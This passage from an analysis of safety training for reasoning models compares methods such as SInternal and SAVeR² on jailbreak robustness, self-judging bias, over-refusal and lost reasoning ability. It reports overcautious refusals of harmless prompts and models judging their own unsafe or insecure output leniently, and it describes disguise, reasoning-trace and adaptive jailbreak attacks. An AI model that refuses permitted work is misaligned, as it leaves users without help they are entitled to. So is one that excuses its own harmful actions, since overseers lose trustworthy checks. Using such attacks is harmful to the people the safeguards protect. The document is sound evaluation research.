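However, the amount of hidden harm is uncertain. Two people reviewed 200 responses from late in two runs with the probability reward. Sixty of these had been confidently passed by Jev but flagged by Qwen3Guard as controversial or worse, and the final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of the sixty. The reviewers often disagreed, and they never agreed that a response Jev had confidently passed was harmful. Nobody reviewed the binary runs, so some of the increase there may come from Qwen3Guard's strictness rather than real harm. A stronger judge would not be an easy fix, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten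 confidently passed responses that humans labeled harmful.

### Leniency towards one's own text

A model that checks its own answers might also judge them leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models rate the same action in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared as the model's own writing, either in its previous turn or earlier in the same reply.

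The models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared to be their own. On coding problems, they rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn and 89% when it was in the same reply, mainly because they rated failing patches higher. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve insecure code that it had written after following a hidden instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

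Merely telling a model that it had written the code changed its average rating by less than half a point. The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had actually written the text. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Moving the text to a new conversation largely avoided the problem, and is an easy precaution for anyone who uses a model to check its own work.

SInternal's training uses this format, since the model reads the answer as part of its input. When the model later answers a user, though, any check happens inside its own reasoning, where Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency. Answer-Then-Check always checks answers inside the model's reasoning. Neither method's paper compares the two settings. A comparison could have the trained model judge one of its own harmful drafts both within the reasoning that produced it and in a new conversation.

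Other studies disagree about why models favour their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models pick ingredients for a story from a fixed list, so that writing style couldn't give the author away. Without labels, the eight models that could rate the selections usefully showed no overall preference for their own once the researchers adjusted for quality. Labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had made it. This label effect is larger than the one Khullar and colleagues saw, perhaps because judging a story idea is more a matter of taste than judging whether code is secure.

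Clear criteria don't remove the bias, however. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass specific tests, and then ran the tests. Eight were significantly more likely to judge that failing code would pass if they had written it themselves, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. A model that misunderstands a problem will write the wrong code and then, for the same reason, judge that it works, so the bias need not be favouritism. On a separate test of instruction following, a majority vote by five judges from different developers reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

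## How well the training holds against unfamiliar attacks

A model that can judge answers should stay safe even when a harmful request is unlike anything in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this for SInternal with six sets of harmful prompts. SInternal beat refusal training on disguised requests. However, one kind of attack on the model's reasoning still succeeded at least 90% of the time until the researchers added reinforcement learning.

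### Four ways an attack can be unfamiliar

An attack may differ from the training data only in its wording. StrongREJECT's requests are openly harmful, so a model that has learned to refuse many such requests only has to recognise another of the same kind.

The model has a harder time with disguises that weren't in its training examples, such as a harmful request hidden inside a screenplay, because it can't rely on recognizing the disguise.

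Some attacks work on the reasoning trace. They test whether a model still answers safely after something has pushed its reasoning towards complying.

No fixed set of prompts can stand in for an adaptive attack, because the attacker keeps looking for whatever this particular model handles badly.

The main studies cover different parts of this range:

| Method | New wording | New disguise | Attack on the trace | Adaptive attack |
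|---|---|---|---|---|
| SInternal | StrongREJECT | Fortress, WildJailbreak, Jailbreak-R1 | H-CoT, Trotter | None |
| Self-ReSET | StrongREJECT, HarmBench | Fortress, WildJailbreak, Jailbreak-R1, Safe Unlearning | H-CoT, unsafe openings | None |
| Answer-Then-Check | StrongREJECT | AutoDAN-Turbo | Attempt to skip the check | PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM |

Zhang and colleagues disguised StrongREJECT's requests using the published version of Jailbreak-R1, a language model that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks. They apparently didn't let it revise the requests in response to the models under test, so the attack probably wasn't adaptive.

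WildJailbreak may not test SInternal on unfamiliar attacks, because some of SInternal's training prompts came from the same dataset. The paper mentions restricting the training data to undisguised prompts so that the jailbreaks would be new, but only in a passage about the other methods. If the restriction also applied to SInternal, the disguises in WildJailbreak were new to it. Fortress is a better test of unfamiliar attacks because experts wrote its prompts separately.

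### Plain and disguised requests

These are the attack success rates before reinforcement learning, in per cent, with Llama-Guard as the judge:

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | Jailbreak-R1 | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained | 50.2 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 39.0 |
| 7B | SafeChain | 48.9 | 46.7 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| 7B | STAR-1 | 2.9 | 15.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 7B | SInternal | 7.0 | 11.8 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
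| 8B | Untrained | 44.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| 8B | SafeChain | 28.8 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 18.4 | 26.2 |
| 8B | SInternal | 1.6 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| 14B | Untrained | 41.2 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 52.6 |
| 14B | SafeChain | 24.9 | 32.9 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| 14B | STAR-1 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 |
| 14B | SInternal | 0.6 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 19.2 |

On plain requests, STAR-1 did better than SInternal on the two smaller models and equally well on the largest. On disguised requests, SInternal did better every time. This suggests that SInternal didn't simply make the models refuse more of everything, because that should have put it ahead on plain requests too.

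The Jailbreak-R1 column shows the effect of a disguise most directly, because its requests are disguised versions of the ones in StrongREJECT. After STAR-1 training, the 14-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 2 of the 313 plain requests and 16 of the disguised ones. After SInternal training, it gave unsafe answers to 2 and 4. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the disguise raised the attack success rate by 12.4 points after STAR-1 and 4.8 points after SInternal. It made little difference to the untrained models, which complied with about half of the plain requests. The smaller increases after SInternal are good evidence that the safety it teaches depends less on what a request looks like than STAR-1's does.

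SInternal's models still gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of the Fortress prompts, and the largest did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The training transferred to disguises written by experts, but a patient user could easily have found one that worked.

STAR-1 showed the same weakness when Zhang and colleagues retrained it for the Self-ReSET study. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 92.4% of STAR-1's answers to HarmBench's plain requests were safe, compared with 85.1% of Self-ReSET's. But on 200 prompts from Safe Unlearning, a collection that covers 20 jailbreak methods, 79.9% of STAR-1's answers were safe, compared with 95.6% of Self-ReSET's. Self-ReSET's training prompts were all undisguised, so these disguises were new to it. Reinforcement learning without the restarts reached 81.3%, so most of Self-ReSET's lead over STAR-1 came from practising recovery.

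### Attacks on the reasoning trace

H-CoT tests whether a model stays safe when misleading reasoning makes compliance seem appropriate. Trotter tests whether long, complicated reasoning weakens a model's safety. The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Starting point | H-CoT | Trotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained | 100 → 96 | 23.7 → 23.7 |
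| 7B | SafeChain | 100 → 96 | 29.8 → 27.3 |
| 7B | STAR-1 | 98 → 98 | 32.3 → 26.3 |
| 7B | SInternal | 92 → 64 | 19.7 → 23.7 |
| 8B | Untrained | 100 → 94 | 37.9 → 14.4 |
| 8B | SafeChain | 100 → 88 | 29.8 → 18.7 |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 100 → 78 | 34.3 → 21.7 |
| 8B | SInternal | 94 → 38 | 26.3 → 11.1 |
| 14B | Untrained | 100 → 96 | 54.0 → 30.8 |
| 14B | SafeChain | 100 → 92 | 44.4 → 23.7 |
| 14B | STAR-1 | 100 → 98 | 49.0 → 28.8 |
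| 14B | SInternal | 90 → 62 | 33.3 → 21.7 |

SInternal alone barely helped against H-CoT. The percentages are consistent with a set of 50 prompts, which would mean that its three models gave 4, 3 and 5 safe answers, while the STAR-1 models gave one in total. Being able to judge a finished answer evidently does little to help a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong. The set may also be unusually hard for these models because its creators designed it to attack DeepSeek's R1, which generated the reasoning these models learned from.

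After reinforcement learning the picture was very different. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 19 of the 50 prompts safely when it started from SInternal and 1 when it started from STAR-1. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the numbers were 31 and 11. (That STAR-1 result makes the paper's claim that only SInternal with reinforcement learning shows any defence against H-CoT a slight exaggeration.)

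I think the H-CoT results are the best evidence that SInternal provides a better foundation for reinforcement learning. All the models failed nearly every time at the start, but those trained with SInternal ended up much safer than the others. On Fortress, the models that were safer at the start were also safer at the end, so SInternal's lead there might only reflect a head start.

This result doesn't prove that the models understand safety, because training on Claude's critiques may only have made them suspicious of misleading text. The 50 prompts also come from a single collection and are probably similar, so a model that learns to see through one may see through many of the others.

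Self-ReSET, which trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning, looks better suited to defending against H-CoT. Under this attack, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Self-ReSET gave safe answers 23.5% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so 37% of the time. With RECAP, which trains models on fixed flawed openings, the rates were only 2% and 10.5%, and with reinforcement learning alone they were 3% and 1%.

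SInternal followed by reinforcement learning did better still on the same two models, with 36% and 62%. The two studies used the same H-CoT collection and judge, and had similar results for reinforcement learning alone, so comparing them is probably reasonable. The comparison suggests that training a model to judge finished answers can prepare it for misleading reasoning at least as well as practising recovery does. A direct test would need to use the same training prompts for both methods. Researchers could also try combining them.

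The Trotter results are weaker evidence for SInternal. Before reinforcement learning, SInternal had the lowest attack success rate at every model size. Afterwards, it led the next-best starting point by 2 to 3 percentage points on the two larger models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its attack success rate rose from 19.7% to 23.7%, which only tied with reinforcement learning alone.

Oddly, among the untrained models, Trotter succeeded 54.0% of the time against the largest but only 23.7% against the smallest. The benchmark's creators argue that better reasoning can make a model easier to attack in this way. A weaker model may fail to follow the complicated reasoning and give an answer that is harmless only because it is useless. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish this inability from safe behavior.

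### How much of the lead could be chance

WildJailbreak's test set had 250 prompts, so the 8-billion-parameter model's rates of 18.4% after STAR-1 and 13.6% after SInternal correspond to 46 and 34 unsafe answers. The whole difference is 12 prompts. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of prompts, an approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

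Here that is 6.4 points. The true difference could therefore plausibly lie anywhere between SInternal being about 2 points worse and 11 points better.

The next table gives the same calculation for all the disguised tests and Trotter. Each entry is SInternal's lead over STAR-1 in percentage points. The paper doesn't state how many prompts Trotter has, but nearly all of its published percentages for Trotter are consistent with 198 prompts.

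| Model | Fortress | WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-R1 | Trotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.6 ± 5.5 | 8.4 ± 7.6 | 3.5 ± 5.4 | 12.6 ± 8.6 |
| 8B | 7.6 ± 5.1 | 4.8 ± 6.4 | 3.2 ± 4.2 | 8.0 ± 9.0 |
| 14B | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.7 | 3.8 ± 2.7 | 15.7 ± 9.6 |

SInternal leads in all 12 comparisons, and its lead exceeds the margin of error in eight. The evidence is strongest for the largest model and weakest for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chance in the choice of prompts cannot plausibly explain the whole pattern.

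The formula assumes that the two models' failures are unrelated, but both models answered the same prompts, so their failures may be related. If the 8-billion-parameter SInternal model failed only on WildJailbreak prompts that the STAR-1 model also failed on, the two would differ on just 12 prompts, all in SInternal's favour, which would almost never happen by chance. If their failures were unrelated, they would differ on about 67 prompts, and a 12-prompt lead would be unremarkable. Releasing the results for each prompt would show how much the failures overlap and whether chance could easily explain the lead.

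The margins also don't include variation between experiments. For the two smaller models, STAR-1's attack success rates on WildJailbreak were 30.0% and 18.4% in the SInternal study, but 25.0% and 16.0% in the Self-ReSET study. The results differ partly because the two teams used different training settings.

However, training can't explain all of the difference between the two studies' results. On Fortress, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 39.0% in one study and 50.4% in the other, even though both used the same judge. That 11-point gap is larger than SInternal's lead over STAR-1 on the same test. The SInternal study took one answer per prompt at the most deterministic setting, while the Self-ReSET study averaged four answers, which may account for much of the gap.

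### What each judge had to decide

SInternal's lead also depends on the judge. The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak responses that each judge accepted, in the main results and in the count of safety checks, where GPT-4o was the judge.

| Model | Training | Llama-Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | STAR-1 | 70.0 | 44.8 |
| 7B | SInternal | 78.4 | 48.4 |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 81.6 | 64.8 |
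| 8B | SInternal | 86.4 | 65.2 |
| 14B | STAR-1 | 81.6 | 59.6 |
| 14B | SInternal | 93.2 | 78.8 |

SInternal has a clear lead with both judges only on the largest model. On the two smaller models, its leads are well within the margin of error when GPT-4o is the judge.

Of the two judges, Llama-Guard only had to decide whether the final answer was unsafe. GPT-4o had to reject a response if an innocent framing had misled the model or if the response gave actionable harmful details.

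Suppose a model agrees to a disguised request for a pirated game but only offers vague advice to look around online. Llama-Guard might accept this answer because it is of little use, while GPT-4o should reject it because the disguise got the model to agree.

Llama-Guard accepted 196 of the 7-billion-parameter SInternal model's answers, and GPT-4o accepted 121. If both judges saw the same 250 prompts, they disagreed on at least 75 answers. Some of these may be harmless answers from a model that the disguise had fooled. Others may be harmful answers that Llama-Guard missed, or safe answers that followed a trace containing harmful details. Human labels for even a small sample would show which is most common.

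Llama-Guard's task is more relevant to a developer who mainly wants to prevent harm. But Zhang and colleagues claim that SInternal teaches models to understand safety, not just to avoid unsafe text, and GPT-4o's task comes closer to testing that. On that task, two of the three models did no better after SInternal than after STAR-1, though 250 prompts may be too few to show a difference.

Neither judge uses the grading methods that come with Fortress and StrongREJECT. Both methods are more precise than a general verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and would help identify answers that sound compliant but contain no harmful information.

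### Repeated attempts and adaptive attacks

The most important omission in the SInternal study is an adaptive attack. Its six sets of prompts don't change in response to the model's answers, and each prompt is tried only once. A determined attacker would rephrase a request after a refusal, and might learn to write text that passes the model's own safety check.

Answer-Then-Check and SEAR have both been tested against attacks of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues could run the same attacks on SInternal without changing its training.

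Even repeating a request finds more failures. In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models working as agents, which the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena gave every model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each, in a sandbox with no internet access. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests.

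The least safe model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. Given five tries at each request, it complied at least once with 68.3% of requests. If its runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 95%, so a model evidently refuses some requests nearly every time and complies with others quite often. Testing each request only once therefore understates the danger, though by less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

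Arena's test also points to a problem with methods that judge finished answers. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action. An agent can do harm before there is an answer to check, so it would have to judge each action before taking it, but SInternal's training examples contain only text replies.

People are also better than fixed tests at finding weaknesses. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, pays contestants to break them. Its November 2026 contest covered 24 models in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts on the first model and about six on the second.

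SInternal's largest model, after reinforcement learning, gave an unsafe answer to 0.4% of WildJailbreak's prompts. Those prompts date from 2024, and nobody adjusted them to this model. GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% measures something quite different, because Gray Swan's contestants could try another attack whenever one failed.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures a model's robustness by how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its automated toolkit, which searches for these jailbreaks by combining known attack techniques. FAR.AI estimated that finding one that worked in every area it tested would cost $58 for Grok 4.5. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000.

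For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so even these figures are optimistic. A similar estimate for SInternal and STAR-1 would be more informative than another fixed set of prompts, because it would measure how much extra work the training creates for an attacker.

### Whether the results apply to current models

The DeepSeek models in the SInternal study are small and date from early 2025, so it is hard to predict what the method would do for a current model. A stronger model might judge its answers better and gain more, or it might have little left to gain because most developers already give their models extensive safety training. Self-ReSET's results aren't independent support for SInternal, because the same researchers worked on both methods.

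Models can still refuse plain harmful requests but comply with disguised ones. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), written for FAR.AI, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger and newer model from the same company. The model refused every plain harmful request, but three fairly simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area. One of these attacks still worked even though it had been public since the previous version of the model.

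This closely resembles the result for the 14-billion-parameter STAR-1 model, which failed on 0.6% of StrongREJECT's plain requests and every request in H-CoT. For both small and large models, a near-perfect score on plain requests is very weak evidence of how a model will perform under attack. SInternal's slightly worse results on StrongREJECT therefore matter much less than its results on the other tests.

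Comparisons between deployed models rarely isolate the effect of training. The Safety Index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), combines five tests, including a version of Fortress and a new test of common adversarial techniques. It scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. These are the conditions an attacker would face, but if a closed model does better, that could be due to its training, a separate filter, or both. The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so for now it leaves out the borderline questions where verification training should make the most difference.

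Gray Swan's own benchmarks show how much current models still differ in resisting attacks. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates are low, but some attacks still succeed even against models from companies with large safety teams.

Developers therefore don't rely on training alone. OpenAI uses training methods such as deliberative alignment and safe completions, but its *How we think about safety and alignment* also describes "defense in depth", which means stacking safety measures so that one can catch what another misses. FAR.AI credits the strongest results on its leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences, including refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

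A separate monitor can read the request and the answer without continuing the reasoning that misled the model, which should help against attacks like H-CoT. A developer can also update the monitor when a new attack appears.

A filter added as a second layer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of disguised requests, a filter that catches 90% of those answers cuts the rate to 2%. If the filter misses the same disguised attacks and catches only a sixth of the unsafe answers, as Llama-Guard did in one of Cao and colleagues' tests, the rate is still nearly 17%. Developers who add a filter to a model trained with SInternal should therefore measure how many of that model's own unsafe answers the filter catches, as well as its general accuracy.

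Developers of open-weight models can't rely on outside safeguards, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without a filter. As Struppek and colleagues point out, developers also can't patch copies that are already in use. Whatever the model learned in training is then the only protection against an attack that appears after its release. Verification training would be most valuable for these models, so the lack of adaptive tests matters even more.

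## Wrongly refused requests and lost reasoning ability

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and safety training can produce a model surprisingly close to this. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on refusals of about 40,000 political requests. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

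Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning, which a count of refusals won't reveal. (Some methods have a running cost too, such as the time Answer-Then-Check spends on drafts.)

### Why judging answers might prevent needless refusals

For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts in which the setting makes an alarming phrase harmless, such as a question about how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of them, even though it usually recognised the setting.

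The prompt contains the word "weapon", but an ordinary answer would be about sticks and planks. A model that considers what it would say has a good reason to answer.

Correct training labels don't prevent a model from refusing harmless requests, because it can fit the labels by memorising refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of why this happens.

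Judging the answer rather than the prompt also allows a more permissive rule. Under OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing, a model had to refuse any prompt that came too close to seeking advice or instructions. Yuan and colleagues describe a newer policy that allows an answer unless it would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a model can now give a broad overview when asked about car thieves' most effective methods.

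SInternal should benefit less directly, because it has models check answers only during training.

### SInternal's results on XSTest

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o count how many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts each model answered in full. These are the percentages before and after reinforcement learning:

| Starting point | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.8 → 93.6 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 95.6 → 99.2 |
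| SafeChain | 98.0 → 94.4 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 96.4 |
| STAR-1 | 77.2 → 89.6 | 86.8 → 93.6 | 94.0 → 96.0 |
| SInternal | 89.6 → 94.3 | 92.0 → 98.4 | 98.0 → 99.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, the three SInternal models answered 31, 13 and 10 more prompts than the corresponding STAR-1 models. Only the 8-billion-parameter SInternal model gave noticeably fewer full answers than its untrained version, with a drop of ten.

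SafeChain did best here but gave little protection against attacks. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern for SafeChain and the opposite for R2D, a method that refused most harmful requests but also many harmless ones.

Other laboratories also found that training on STAR-1 causes many needless refusals. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that needless refusals on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. Zhang and colleagues' STAR-1 model may have done better because they also trained it on STAR-1's 915 extra harmless prompts.

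SInternal was trained on 1,000 more harmless prompts, taken from WildJailbreak, so its lead over STAR-1 may come partly from the data and not just from judging answers. Reinforcement learning, which gives no reward for refusing a harmless prompt, closed much of the gap on the smallest model.

### How much reasoning ability the models lost

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the title phrase to name the reasoning performance that a model loses through safety training. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a short stock reasoning trace and an immediate refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The chat model that s1.1 was built from had scored 40.8%, so the safety training more than erased the gain from reasoning training.

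Training on 1,000 SafeChain examples with long traces lowered scores by only 7.1 points, though 30.8% of answers were still harmful. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost just 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after the same training. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was smaller because SafeChain's traces came from a related DeepSeek model. If so, training a model on its own writing should reduce its reasoning ability less.

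*SAVeR²* gives the tax a formula. If $J_r$ is a model's average reasoning score, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its parameters before and after safety training, the tax is

$$T_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big).$$

For s1.1-32B and the short refusals, that is 30.9 points.

SInternal's first stage reduced the model's reasoning ability very little. The table shows the percentage scores Zhang and colleagues report on two mathematics tests, before and after reinforcement learning. The model gets one attempt at each MATH problem and 16 at each AIME problem, where one correct answer is enough.

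| Model | Starting point | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained | 89.2 → 88.8 | 80.0 → 80.0 |
| 7B | SafeChain | 82.4 → 86.6 | 83.3 → 76.7 |
| 7B | STAR-1 | 88.8 → 89.2 | 83.3 → 80.0 |
| 7B | SInternal | 88.4 → 89.8 | 83.3 → 83.3 |
| 8B | Untrained | 85.2 → 81.8 | 83.3 → 66.7 |
| 8B | SafeChain | 74.2 → 80.0 | 66.7 → 56.7 |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 81.8 → 83.8 | 76.7 → 60.0 |
| 8B | SInternal | 84.4 → 84.2 | 80.0 → 60.0 |
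| 14B | Untrained | 88.2 → 89.8 | 86.7 → 80.0 |
| 14B | SafeChain | 85.2 → 89.8 | 83.3 → 80.0 |
| 14B | STAR-1 | 89.6 → 89.4 | 83.3 → 80.0 |
| 14B | SInternal | 89.6 → 89.6 | 86.7 → 80.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, no SInternal model lost more than 0.8 points on MATH or one question on AIME. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 11 points on MATH when trained with SafeChain, which used the same training settings but over three times as many examples. SInternal may disturb mathematical reasoning less because it doesn't train the model on new reasoning traces.

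The results are different with reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.3% on AIME before any safety training and 60.0% after both of SInternal's stages. AIME has only 30 questions, so the model went from 25 correct answers to 18. If the two results were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points, nearly as large as the 23-point drop.

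Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because all four versions of this model lost at least 10 points during reinforcement learning. The version without earlier safety training fell to 66.7%, answering two more questions correctly than the SInternal version. So most of the loss came from this second stage, regardless of the earlier training.

A drop in score is also harder to dismiss when the model gets 16 attempts at each question. A model that solves a question on 20% of its tries has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so most of the questions it no longer gets credit for had probably become very hard for it.

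The cause may have been a limit on response length rather than the safety training. Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning and penalised those longer than 4,096, while the AIME test allowed 16,384. A model that learned to stop early would get fewer hard competition problems right but lose few of the easier ones in MATH, which is roughly what happened. Repeating the training with a higher cap would test this explanation.

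### SAVeR²: removing the conflict between safety and reasoning

SAVeR² mixes safety prompts and reasoning problems in reinforcement learning, and changes any safety update that would make the model worse at reasoning.

The method starts with a short warm-up on 100 harmful prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model writes a trace that assesses the request, identifies its malicious intent and justifies a refusal, followed by an answer that refuses and suggests a safe alternative. The SAVeR² paper criticises earlier methods for depending on ready-made safety traces, but its own warm-up still teaches a fixed pattern that always ends in refusal.

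During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o gives each response to a harmful prompt four scores between 0 and 1, which the researchers add together with equal weight:

- The safety reasoning reward is for a trace that explicitly assesses the risks.
- The non-maliciousness reward is for keeping harmful content out of both the trace and the answer.
- The consistency reward is for an answer that follows from the trace.
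- The usefulness reward is for constructive advice alongside any refusal.

For consistency, 0.4 of the score depends on whether the answer follows logically from the trace, 0.3 on whether it avoids new information, and 0.3 on whether it takes the same position on safety as the trace. If a trace concludes that linking to a pirated game would be wrong and the answer links to it anyway, the response loses at least the 0.3 for safety.

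Without the consistency reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on BSA, which tests whether models identify risks in their reasoning as well as answer safely, fell from 78.0 to 47.9. Its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell only from 98.4% to 93.2%, so the reward matters more for the model's reasoning than for the safety of its final answers.

The protection for reasoning works on gradients, the directions in which training would change the parameters. Let $g_s$ be the direction for safety and $g_r$ the direction for reasoning. If their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, a small step along $g_s$ makes reasoning worse. SAVeR² replaces $g_s$ with

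$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

When the two directions don't conflict, the minimum is zero and the safety update stays the same. When they do, the formula removes only the part of the safety update that points against reasoning, which is the smallest change that eliminates the conflict.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_s = (1, -5)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$. The inner product is $1 - 5 = -4$, and $\lVert g_r\rVert^2 = 2$, so

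$$\tilde g_s = (1, -5) + 2\,(1, 1) = (3, -3).$$

The corrected safety update $(3, -3)$ has an inner product of zero with $g_r$, so it neither helps nor harms reasoning. Adding the reasoning update gives a total of $(4, -2)$, whose inner product with $g_r$ is $+2$. Without the correction, the total would have been $(2, -4)$, with an inner product of $-2$, and the model would have got worse at reasoning despite being trained on it.

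This guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the reasoning problems used to calculate $g_r$. SAVeR² chooses those problems from a larger pool by keeping the ones that conflict least with the safety update, so that the correction removes less of the update. It therefore leaves out the problems that the safety update would harm most, and the correction doesn't directly protect them.

### What SAVeR² achieved

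SAVeR² trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models and the full 671-billion-parameter R1. The table gives average percentages for the distilled models before and after training. The second column covers mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14B | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

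R1's score on the BSA test rose from 47.1 to 78.4, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The team didn't report mathematics or coding scores for this model, so the largest run provides little evidence about lost reasoning ability.

These are good results, but the claim that the method eliminates the safety tax is too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or from 66 problems solved to 56. Its average hardly changed because it improved on some other tests. The correction made a modest difference. Without it, the model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH500 and solved two fewer coding problems.

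Needless refusals are a bigger problem. The team trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one with harmless prompts that look harmful and one without them. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each version refused on three tests, and its average percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
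| Untrained | 3 | 3 | 8 | 51.7 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts | 42 | 36 | 65 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 96.1 |

The safety and reasoning scores in the paper's main results match the version trained without harmless prompts, which refused 42% of XSTest's safe prompts. The paper gives no reasoning scores for the version that refused only 10%, so it is unclear whether one model can achieve the advertised safety, reasoning ability and low refusal rate together.

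Even the better version refused 39% of FalseReject's test prompts, although its harmless training prompts came from the same collection. The grading instructions may be partly to blame. They give points for separating the risky parts of a request and explaining the risks, but a truly harmless question has no risky parts. SAVeR² also rewards the model for finding malicious intent in the prompt, so it keeps much of refusal training's focus on prompts. (SEAR's competing rewards go the other way and encourage the model to explore a harmful reading before it answers.)

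### Refusing some requests within a topic

López-Ávila and colleagues study the harder problem of training a model to refuse some requests on a topic while answering others. For example, a school might want a civics tutor that explains elections but won't write propaganda. The two kinds of request are hard to tell apart because both are about politics and use much the same words.

The researchers built pairs of prompts to teach and test the distinction between harmless requests and those the model should refuse. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the other is a request for a text condemning its enforcement of that policy as malicious. Many general-purpose assistants would write that text, so whoever deploys the model chooses which requests it should refuse.

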